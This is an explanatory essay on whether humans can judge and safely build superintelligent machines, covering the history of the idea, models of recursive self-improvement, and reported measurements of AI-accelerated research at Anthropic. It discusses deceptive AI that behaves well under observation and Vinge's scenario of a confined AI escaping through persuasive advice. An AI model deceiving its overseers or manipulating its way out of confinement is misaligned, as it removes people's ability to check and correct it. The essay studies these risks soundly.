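# Whether humans can be trusted to judge and build machines more intelligent than themselves

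## What the question asks

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, but several leading AI companies intend to. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that his firm is above all "a *superintelligence* research company". Some people think human engineers are fit to do this work. Others disagree, for several reasons. Some doubt that anyone can judge a mind more capable than their own, and some think the engineering is too poorly understood. Others expect competing companies to cut corners, or think no company has the right to take such a risk on everyone's behalf.

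The usual starting point is a definition by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement. They also speak of a threshold beyond which AI would drive its own development, though they use the term in several senses.

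Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. On Good's account, the designers would have to ask the machine how to control it. But its answer is worth having only if the machine is already docile, so someone has to establish that in some way other than asking it.

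### The history of the question

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing challenged the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them. In 1951 he also considered what would follow if they could. A machine that could think might think better than people do, "and then where should we be?" *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the rest of his warning, that even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, the species ought to "feel greatly humbled".

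Good returned to the subject repeatedly over forty years. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, thought that an intelligence explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". This is an early statement of what researchers now call alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers, or people generally, want. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed that the machines would arrive in 1978. The 1965 paper opened by asserting that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

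Good later changed his mind. In a 1998 biographical note for an award, which Barrat found among Good's papers, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up Good's definition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and drew the darker conclusion that such a machine would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He did not believe that laws could prevent it, because whoever obeyed them would lose the advantage to someone else.

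In 2008, Hugo de Garis made the question political in *The Artilect War* by asking whether humanity should build "godlike" machines at all. He expected people to divide into Cosmists, who want to build them, and Terrans, who would fight to prevent it, and he forecast a war between them that would kill billions. De Garis, who called himself highly ambivalent, ended his talks by asking audiences to vote on whether to build such machines despite the risk that they might wipe out humanity. The votes ranged from about 60/40 in favor to 60/40 against. A show of hands after a lecture is a poor survey, but it does suggest that some people who had just heard the risk described were still willing to accept it.

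Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, a company building the most advanced AI systems. In an essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power. He thought it deeply unclear whether humanity's social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity to wield it".

### Why the makers cannot read off a machine's aims

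Programmers write the rules of ordinary software. If a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, a programmer wrote that feature. Engineers train a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and AI agents, rather than writing its rules. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and have it predict the next word in a passage of text. A training program compares the prediction with the real word and changes all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of writing, and no person chooses any of the numbers.

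A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular tasks, for instance by reinforcing answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. Developers increasingly use this stage to improve models' capabilities, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific assessment. Good had expected something similar in 1962, when he compared training an intelligent machine to training a baby, by demonstration and reinforcement. He remarked that people would tend to speak of a machine's "judgement" when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision.

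In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei borrows a colleague's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the network's general design, the data and the training method, much as a gardener chooses the plant and the trellis. They then have to discover what forms inside the network, because no line of code specifies what the system is trying to do.

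Developers watch how a model behaves, but this works badly for detecting deception, the fault that worries them most, because a deceptive system would behave well under observation. Amodei compares this kind of testing to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. Developers can also study a model's internal workings, a field called interpretability. Most single units in a language model respond to many unrelated concepts, but researchers have learned to pick out combinations of units, called features, that each correspond to one recognisable idea. Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and Amodei believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. The researchers could also follow short chains of reasoning. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas activated features for Dallas, then Texas, then Austin.

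The makers of AI models can find some of the faults in them. In one Anthropic exercise, a team planted a fault in a model, and several other teams, some of them using interpretability tools, worked out what was wrong. That is encouraging, but those teams knew there was a fault to find, and showing that a model has none is much harder. Amodei bet in 2025 that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he also thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

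### Judging, building and trust

Judging a superintelligence means telling whether its work is sound and its aims acceptable. Building one is a different ability, and it is possible to have either without the other. Most people can judge a chair they could not make, while a company can train a model with a procedure it fully understands and still be unable to tell whether the model is honest.

Trust also has parts. Trusting a surgeon, for example, involves competence, reliability and authority. Competence is the ability to perform the operation. Reliability is the disposition to do it properly, which includes arriving sober and calling the operation off if the scan shows no need for it, even when the fee depends on going ahead. Authority is the right to operate, which requires a licence and the patient's consent. Skill can't make up for a lack of authority, since a brilliant surgeon who operates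 on someone who refused still wrongs that person.

The comparison is limited because surgeons have the results of earlier operations to show, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence. A botched operation also mainly harms the patient who agreed to it, while an out-of-control machine could harm people who were never asked.

With these distinctions, the claim that humans can be trusted to judge and build machines more intelligent than themselves becomes an argument with four premises:

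1. People can judge a machine more intelligent than they are.
2. People can build such a machine safely.
3. The builders will act on what they know, even when that means delaying or stopping.
4. The builders are entitled to proceed.

Humans can be trusted to judge and build machines more intelligent than themselves only if they can judge such machines, can build them safely, will act on what they know, and are entitled to proceed. The first two premises concern competence, the third reliability, and the fourth authority. If the first three, which are factual, each have a four-in-five chance of being true and are independent, the chance that all three are true is only about one half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). But people who cannot judge a machine will have trouble knowing whether they have built it safely, so the three are more likely to be all true or all false than this calculation assumes.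 The fourth is a question of right, which no experiment alone could settle.

The older writers had already found reasons to doubt each premise. On judging, Vinge was responding to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that a prisoner with years to think, by the prisoner's own clock, could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free. The argument depends on the prisoner wanting to get out and on the masters following advice they have not managed to check. It is a good reason to fear unchecked advice, but a weaker reason to think that checking is impossible.

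Vinge doubted that such machines could be built safely, because he thought any rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able. Competition would then favour the dangerous versions, so his doubt is also about the builders' conduct. De Garis continued his work despite his own warning. In 2000 he said on television that he feared for his grandchildren, who would probably die in the war he foresaw. In 2008 he was directing a four-year project in China to build an artificial brain out of 15,000 evolved neural-network modules. He is only one man, though, and the project was very far from a godlike machine.

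On the question of entitlement, de Garis's Terrans complain that the Cosmists would be risking the lives of people who had objected, as well as their own. Good wanted there eventually to be only one machine more intelligent than humans, controlled by the United Nations. He said this would prevent conflict between rival machines, but it would also have taken the decision away from the builders.

### What "more intelligent than humans" can mean

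All four premises refer to a machine more intelligent than people, a phrase the writer Kevin Kelly considers meaningless in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He argues that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities, and that a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus can't be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel remembers the location of several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and a calculator already outperforms people at arithmetic. Kelly predicts that machines will beat people on many dimensions, but that no single machine will be better than people at everything they do, because every design involves trade-offs.

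The point about scales is sound, but superintelligence can be defined without a single scale. Kolt defines it by results, as AI agents that "generally outperform humans" in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a much higher standard, requiring a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. It gives the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The machine would have to do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. It would still be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", since physical and mathematical limits would apply to it too.

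For theoretical grounding, Genewein and colleagues refer to a measure devised by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores an agent by its average performance over all computable tasks. The score of an agent π is the sum, over every task μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where V is the agent's expected reward on the task and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. Simpler tasks therefore count for more. Kelly is right to the extent that the weights are a choice, and two agents with different strengths might swap ranks under different weights. But if a machine does at least as well as people on every task and better on some, it scores higher under any positive weights.

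Real systems are better at some tasks than others, and a machine can be too capable for people to check easily without exceeding them at everything. If it is worse than a child at counting the objects in a picture but better than its makers at programming and persuasion, they will already find it difficult to check when it programs or persuades. "Exceeds human intelligence" can therefore mean, at a minimum, that a machine is better than its judges at the work they have to judge.

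By December 2026, AI systems were doing this in some fields. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. AI had also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and had found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. According to Axios, AI was already doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products in January, including Anthropic's own AI. The abilities remained uneven. In February, heise online described general-purpose models that excelled at complex work but failed at counting objects, and Genewein and colleagues judged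 current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to match an ordinary person across most cognitive tasks.

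## The threshold at which AI takes over its own development

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine implies that it could design a better one. He then claims that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but this also requires each improvement to help with the next by more than the remaining problems get harder, a premise he left out.

If the gains shrink quickly enough, machines that design their own successors can keep improving forever without becoming much better than the original. Suppose each machine designs a better successor, but the gain halves every time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Even if the line never ends, no machine in it will be as much as 22% better than the original.

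### Older ideas of a threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, studied the logic of machines, including machines that build other machines. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Von Neumann Self-Reproducing Automata*, he identified a threshold of complexity below which a machine can only build machines simpler than itself, and above which it can build machines that are equally complex or more so. This supports Good's first step, because it means that it is logically possible for a machine to make something more complicated than itself. But it gives no reason to expect an explosion, since a more complicated machine need not be more capable, and the theory does not address how quickly the next improvement would come.

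Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms, and the reaction grows only if each split causes more than one further split on average. If the average is 0.9, a thousand splits dwindle to about 350 after ten rounds. If it is 1.1, they grow to about 2,600. Good's argument did not include a quantity that had to pass such a threshold. But intelligence is harder to measure than neutrons, which instruments can count, because a score for intelligence depends on the choice of tests, and testing takes time. For example, confirming that a new chess program beats the old one in 51% of games takes roughly ten thousand games.

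The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different dividing line in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described the speed at which a system improves as the design effort going into it divided by its resistance to being improved. His "crossover" is the point beyond which most of that effort comes from the system itself rather than from people. Progress can slow down after crossover if resistance rises faster than effort, and it can speed up before crossover if AI is a very productive assistant.

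### Four meanings of the threshold

People use "recursive self-improvement" for several different events. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists and AI evaluators, separates them to work out when each would happen.

| Event | Definition |
|---|---|
| AI could do the research | AI can make improvements on its own that at least match those of human researchers, at equal cost. |
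| AI does all the research | No human labour remains in the process that improves AI. |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. |
| Unlimited growth | AI capability reaches infinity in a finite time. |

Each of these can happen without the one below it. A company whose AI could do all the research might still employ people because the law requires it or organisations change slowly. Progress at a laboratory with no human researchers might also slow if good ideas run out faster than its AI improves.

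AI progress can accelerate without full automation of AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. In his equations, AI never takes over the last of these tasks, yet progress can still accelerate without outside help, provided the human share shrinks quickly enough. Growth can also keep accelerating forever without becoming infinite at any date, and the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes whole families of such growth curves in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

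The phrase "intelligence explosion" is confusing for the same reason. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for unlimited growth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it for a much more modest burst in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Finding infinite intelligence absurd is no reason to doubt an explosion in this second sense.

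### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The condition depends on elasticity, the economists' term for the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more fertiliser produces 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity of wheat output with respect to fertiliser is 0.3.

Cunningham and colleagues apply this to algorithmic efficiency, which they call A. When engineers find a way to train an equally capable system with half the computing power, A doubles. The growth rate of A is the flow of new improvements divided by A.

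Suppose A rises by 1%. If the flow of improvements also rises by 1%, the growth rate stays the same, because it equals the flow divided by A. Growth slows if the flow rises by less than 1% and speeds up if it rises by more. So progress accelerates by itself only if the total elasticity of the flow to A exceeds 1.

A rise in A changes the flow by two routes. Past discoveries may suggest new ones, or they may have used up the easy ones, and the self-feedback elasticity measures the net effect. The other route runs through AI. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find more improvements. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it, since the effect of one link passes through the next. The condition is therefore:

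self-feedback elasticity + (elasticity of capability to efficiency × elasticity of improvements to capability) > 1

If the self-feedback elasticity is 0.4, a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% rise in capability raises the flow of improvements by 0.5%, then the total elasticity is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.8. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the flow of improvements by only 1.74, so efficiency's growth rate falls. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about 14 months, and the first ten take about 20 years in total.

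If the same 1% rise in capability instead raises the flow by 1%, the total becomes 0.4 + (0.8 × 1) = 1.2. The second doubling then takes about ten and a half months, and all ten take less than six years. The number of researchers and the supply of chips stay the same in both cases.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the self-feedback elasticity is well below 1, and progress has stayed steady only because these industries have employed more and more researchers. The loop through AI would have to make up the whole difference, and no earlier technology has done that much of the work of inventing its successor.

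### What the available numbers suggest

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the loop is to the threshold by splitting the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1. One factor is the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They take both to have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

Another factor is how much capability rises when algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The score rises by about 4.5 points each time computing power doubles, and they assume it rises by the same amount when algorithmic efficiency doubles. This gives an elasticity of 6.5 in their units.

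The remaining factor is how much research effort rises when AI becomes one point more capable. Since 1 × 6.5 × this factor must exceed 1, the factor must exceed about 0.15. A one-point gain, the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would have to make the company's research 15% more productive.

The actual increase in productivity per point is estimated to be about 9%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them roughly four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025. An increase of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, gives about that fourfold gain, whereas 15% per point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive.

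Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and both numbers are weakly supported. They think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true response below 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the response to be rising, so the latest point may have had a larger effect than the earlier ones. They say they have "almost no evidence" for the response of research effort to capability.

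The required gain of 15% is also uncertain, because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year. The paper lists other published estimates of that growth, including one of tenfold a year that covers the whole process of making a model. Using tenfold and changing nothing else lowers the required gain to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. Using 2.5-fold raises it to about 18%. The conclusion that AI has not reached self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends on which of these widely differing estimates is used. This is the best calculation available, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on the gap between 9% and 15%.

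### Crossing the threshold without a smarter model

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a similar number for AI research, the realised gain divided by hardening. Realised gain is how strongly an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, after losses along the way. Hardening is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds of development if the number is above 1, and its effects die away if the number is below 1.

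This is close to the elasticity condition. Hardening corresponds to the amount by which the self-feedback elasticity falls short of 1, and the gain corresponds to the loop through AI. Burtsev also splits the gain in two, separating how much a more capable AI could in principle speed up research from how much of that speedup carries over to the next system. Only part of it remains after testing, integration, training and release.

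Suppose the potential gain is 3, hardening is 2, and half of the gain survives. The reproduction number is 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75, so improvements fade. If the company changes its procedures so that 80% of the gain survives, the number becomes 3 × 0.8 / 2 = 1.2, and improvements build on each other even though the AI model is no smarter than before.

The starting values come from one of Burtsev's scenarios. They are illustrative because nobody has measured these quantities. In his scenario, the surviving share rises only as AI becomes more capable, and hardening rises with it. By the time 80% survives, hardening has reached about 2.3 and the reproduction number is only about 1.03. A company that improved its procedures without waiting for a better model would get the full effect.

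Human review can limit how much of one model's gain passes to the next, as can limited capacity for experiments and the need to run AI-written code securely. A company under pressure to move faster could therefore cross the threshold through a management decision to check AI-written changes less before they go into the next model. It could also cross the threshold while keeping its reviewers. Burtsev points out that a process with many human reviewers can pass on most of the gain if they work efficiently, while a fully automatic one can lose most of it if its output keeps failing tests. Nobody can therefore locate the threshold by examining a model alone, because the same model might be above it in one company and below it in another.

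Fast progress is poor evidence that AI has crossed the threshold. In Burtsev's basic equations, extra money and computing power speed up both the loop's benefits and the hardening equally, so they make progress faster without changing the reproduction number. A system just past the threshold can also look ordinary. Suppose the number is 1.2 and each improvement takes half a year to affect later research. An initial advantage then takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much research the company does during each half-year.

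Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements through published work, shared software or staff who change jobs. Neither would sustain acceleration alone, but their combined number is 1.1. A regulator who inspected each company separately would find both below the threshold.

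### Scarce computing power

Researchers have to test new algorithms, and the tests need chips. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. A large number of AI researchers might produce ideas far faster than the company could test them.

Whether this stops an explosion depends on how large the experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data available suggest software improvements alone cannot set off an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms would not solve this problem, because they reduce the compute needed for training and for experiments by the same proportion. Large experiments may be necessary because small ones might mislead researchers about what works at full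 scale. But researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small runs, and AI might help them do it better. Chan and colleagues leave the question open because there is too little data.

Algorithms may also need large machines to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which capability equals computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency stops counting once it exceeds computing power. With 100 units of computing power, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further, even to a million, adds nothing without more chips.

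Past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones, which is some evidence for a weaker version of this claim. But developers were building ever larger systems at the time, so they had little reason to look for methods suited to small ones. A company short of chips would look for such methods and might find them.

It could also buy more chips, since more capable AI brings in more money. That loop is slow because factories and data centres take years to build, and people can obstruct it. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

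### Ideas that get harder to find

The strongest historical argument against an intelligence explosion is that research gets harder in almost every field economists have studied. Estimates for AI measure the return to research, which is the number of times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, better software amounts to more researchers, so progress accelerates when the return is above 1.

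Chan and colleagues use estimates from three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If those values held and nothing else slowed progress, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

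Those central values are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval extends below 1, in one case to 0.38. The data also come from years when computing power was growing very quickly, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better ideas may have come from more chips. If the supply of chips were fixed, the return could be lower. However, most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which suggests the return could be higher.

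Tadepalli's more basic objection is that such calculations treat a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to a strong one. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it gets out of each chip on those tasks.

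Acceleration requires enough improvement in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster but still has to wait for people to do theirs. Greater capability lets AI take on more of those tasks, but without efficiency gains, a fixed number of chips has less computing power for each one.

Tadepalli estimates from recent trends that the return is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and each must exceed 1 for an explosion. The plausible range for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew every input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it reflects his choice of ranges, and his equations leave out the computing power needed for training and experiments. The more solid finding is that efficiency was the weaker of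 the two in 80% of draws. Knowing efficiency's true rate of growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

A direct test of AI agents as researchers gives some support to the sceptics. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found easy improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human effort kept producing gains for longer. The result is a reason to doubt that adding more copies of the same AI is enough, but it is little evidence about more capable models, which would presumably get further.

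### Missing research judgement

Research includes deciding which problems are worth working on, and people still do most of that. If people do 10% of the work at their old speed and AI does the rest instantly, the whole job goes only ten times faster.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that AI systems improve themselves most reliably when something outside them, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can check the result. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Nearly all the surveyed work improves a system against a fixed standard. Very little deals with systems that also rewrite the standard, which a fully independent AI researcher would eventually have to do. Better checking would help with part of the problem of choosing research directions,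 but someone would still have to decide what is worth checking, which a checker cannot do.

The usual reply is that the human share will keep shrinking. Tadepalli estimates that each time AI doubles the length of the tasks it can complete, it takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Two doublings would cut a human share of 10% to 1.6% and raise the limit on the overall speed-up from 10 times to about 60, even if faster work on one task could not make up for slow work on another. The estimate assumes that long tasks are the hard ones. Choosing a good research direction can take only an afternoon but may still be hard, because the value of the choice may not be clear for years.

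Judgement may also matter less for the loop than for science as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Improving an algorithm often has a clear score, such as the computation needed to reach a given result, so AI's progress could accelerate there while remaining slow in messier work. They think this is the more likely outcome in the near term. The concern is that such an AI could be far better than its makers at designing AI and still have poor judgement about most other things.

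### Runs that start and then end

A feedback loop that passes the threshold of 1 can fall below it again. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that stage free, the total cost only falls to $50 million and stays there until someone improves the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are likely, because AI will be better at some parts of the work than others.

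Ord explains why no run could reach infinity unless something very unusual happened. In the earlier example with a total of 1.2, each doubling took 13% less time than the one before. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. But designing, training and testing a new system takes time on every trip around the loop. If no trip ever took less than a month, at most 92 would fit into 7.7 years, and 92 finite improvements add up to a finite total.

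Infinitely many rounds of AI improvement can fit into a finite time only if the rounds shrink quickly enough, as when each takes half as long as the last. Rounds of a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on would not shrink fast enough. The largest training runs can currently take three months or more, although companies can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

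Ord thinks progress in a run of AI self-improvement would plausibly speed up as AI replaced human work and shortened each development cycle, then continue at a fast but steady rate once the cycles could get no shorter, and finally level off. The ceiling might come from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, any of which could be far below the limits of intelligence. The ceiling could also be far above human ability, but the argument doesn't establish how high it would be.

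Even a run that ends early could bring the later stages of AI development much closer together. For comparison, Burtsev sets a baseline in which AI gives no help to AI research, and artificial general intelligence, meaning broadly human-level competence, arrives after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With a gain of 3, the reproduction number rises only slightly above 1 and drops back below it before general intelligence arrives, yet general intelligence still comes after about 13 years and superintelligence after about 25. With a gain of 15, superintelligence follows general intelligence by less than six months. These dates depend entirely on Burtsev's assumptions and are not forecasts.

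Even a temporary acceleration could take away most of the time between systems, which people need to judge each one before it helps build the next. They would also have trouble telling what kind of acceleration they were in, since Ord shows that people can't tell from any finite stretch of growth whether a process will explode. He suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report how long each cycle of the loop takes them.

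## How close AI companies are to the threshold, and who says so

Outsiders can see how good the public models are, but only the companies know how much of their own research AI does. So most of the evidence about how close they are to the threshold comes from firms with a stake in the answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and two outside groups have measured how much research AI can do and whether AI progress has sped up. Both bear on the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which nobody has measured directly.

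### Anthropic's figures about its own research

In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported internal company data in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its shared codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, the share had been in the low single digits. The figure of 90% or more that Anthropic's leaders have given publicly also counts scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark wrote that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code, not its quality.

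The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the share of research it does. An engineer who decides what to build and checks the result is still doing the part that takes judgement, even if Claude writes every line. Anthropic also found that human review became a new bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code.

Anthropic also runs a test that is closer to research. It gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting program was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as real gains in training speed.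 But every model got the same program, so it is fair to compare the models with each other and with the person.

Anthropic got a more mixed result when it tested how well its models choose what to try next in an investigation. This is a fuzzy task, meaning that it lacks the clear, agreed criteria of success that a crisp task such as speeding up a program has. The company picked 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 at which a researcher had gone astray while working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It showed a model only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, the following April, won 64%.

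Those figures measure how often a model avoids a mistake that a researcher is known to have made. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the two rates held generally, the model would match the researchers overall only if about two-thirds of their decisions were wrong turns (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 50%), and Anthropic's researchers presumably do better than that. The second set of moments also tested the judge, a copy of Claude, for bias, since a judge that simply rated Claude's ideas higher would have done so there too. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is more informative than either number alone, because both were measured on the same moments.

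Favaro and Clark wrote that "we are not there yet" on recursive self-improvement. They also argued that the judgement AI still lacks may matter less than it seems, since most AI progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI can speed up research considerably while people still choose its direction, and models should improve noticeably faster.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

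Testing for that effect requires scores for models that the company has not released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on such scores. The evaluators, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal records of test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work but did not pay METR. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

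Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The publicly visible evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the composite test score that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calibration. Since October 2025 the score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of earlier progress in one year. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions, including how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The published scores are therefore much stronger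 evidence that Anthropic sped up than evidence for any particular multiple.

The unreleased models continue along the steeper line, which makes it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue this. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump combined with a smaller acceleration also fits well, with a slope after Mythos about 1.63 times as steep as before.

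METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace of progress has doubled, that implies it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. One researcher told METR that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so staff skipped some experiments, but that with AI's help they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and METR called its own estimate substantially uncertain.

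METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". AI was therefore not yet doing all the research at Anthropic. The company was closer to the situation in Tadepalli's model, where progress accelerates while people still do some of the work.

### What a doubling implies about the researchers

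Overall progress can double in speed only if research work speeds up by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out how much more in two steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

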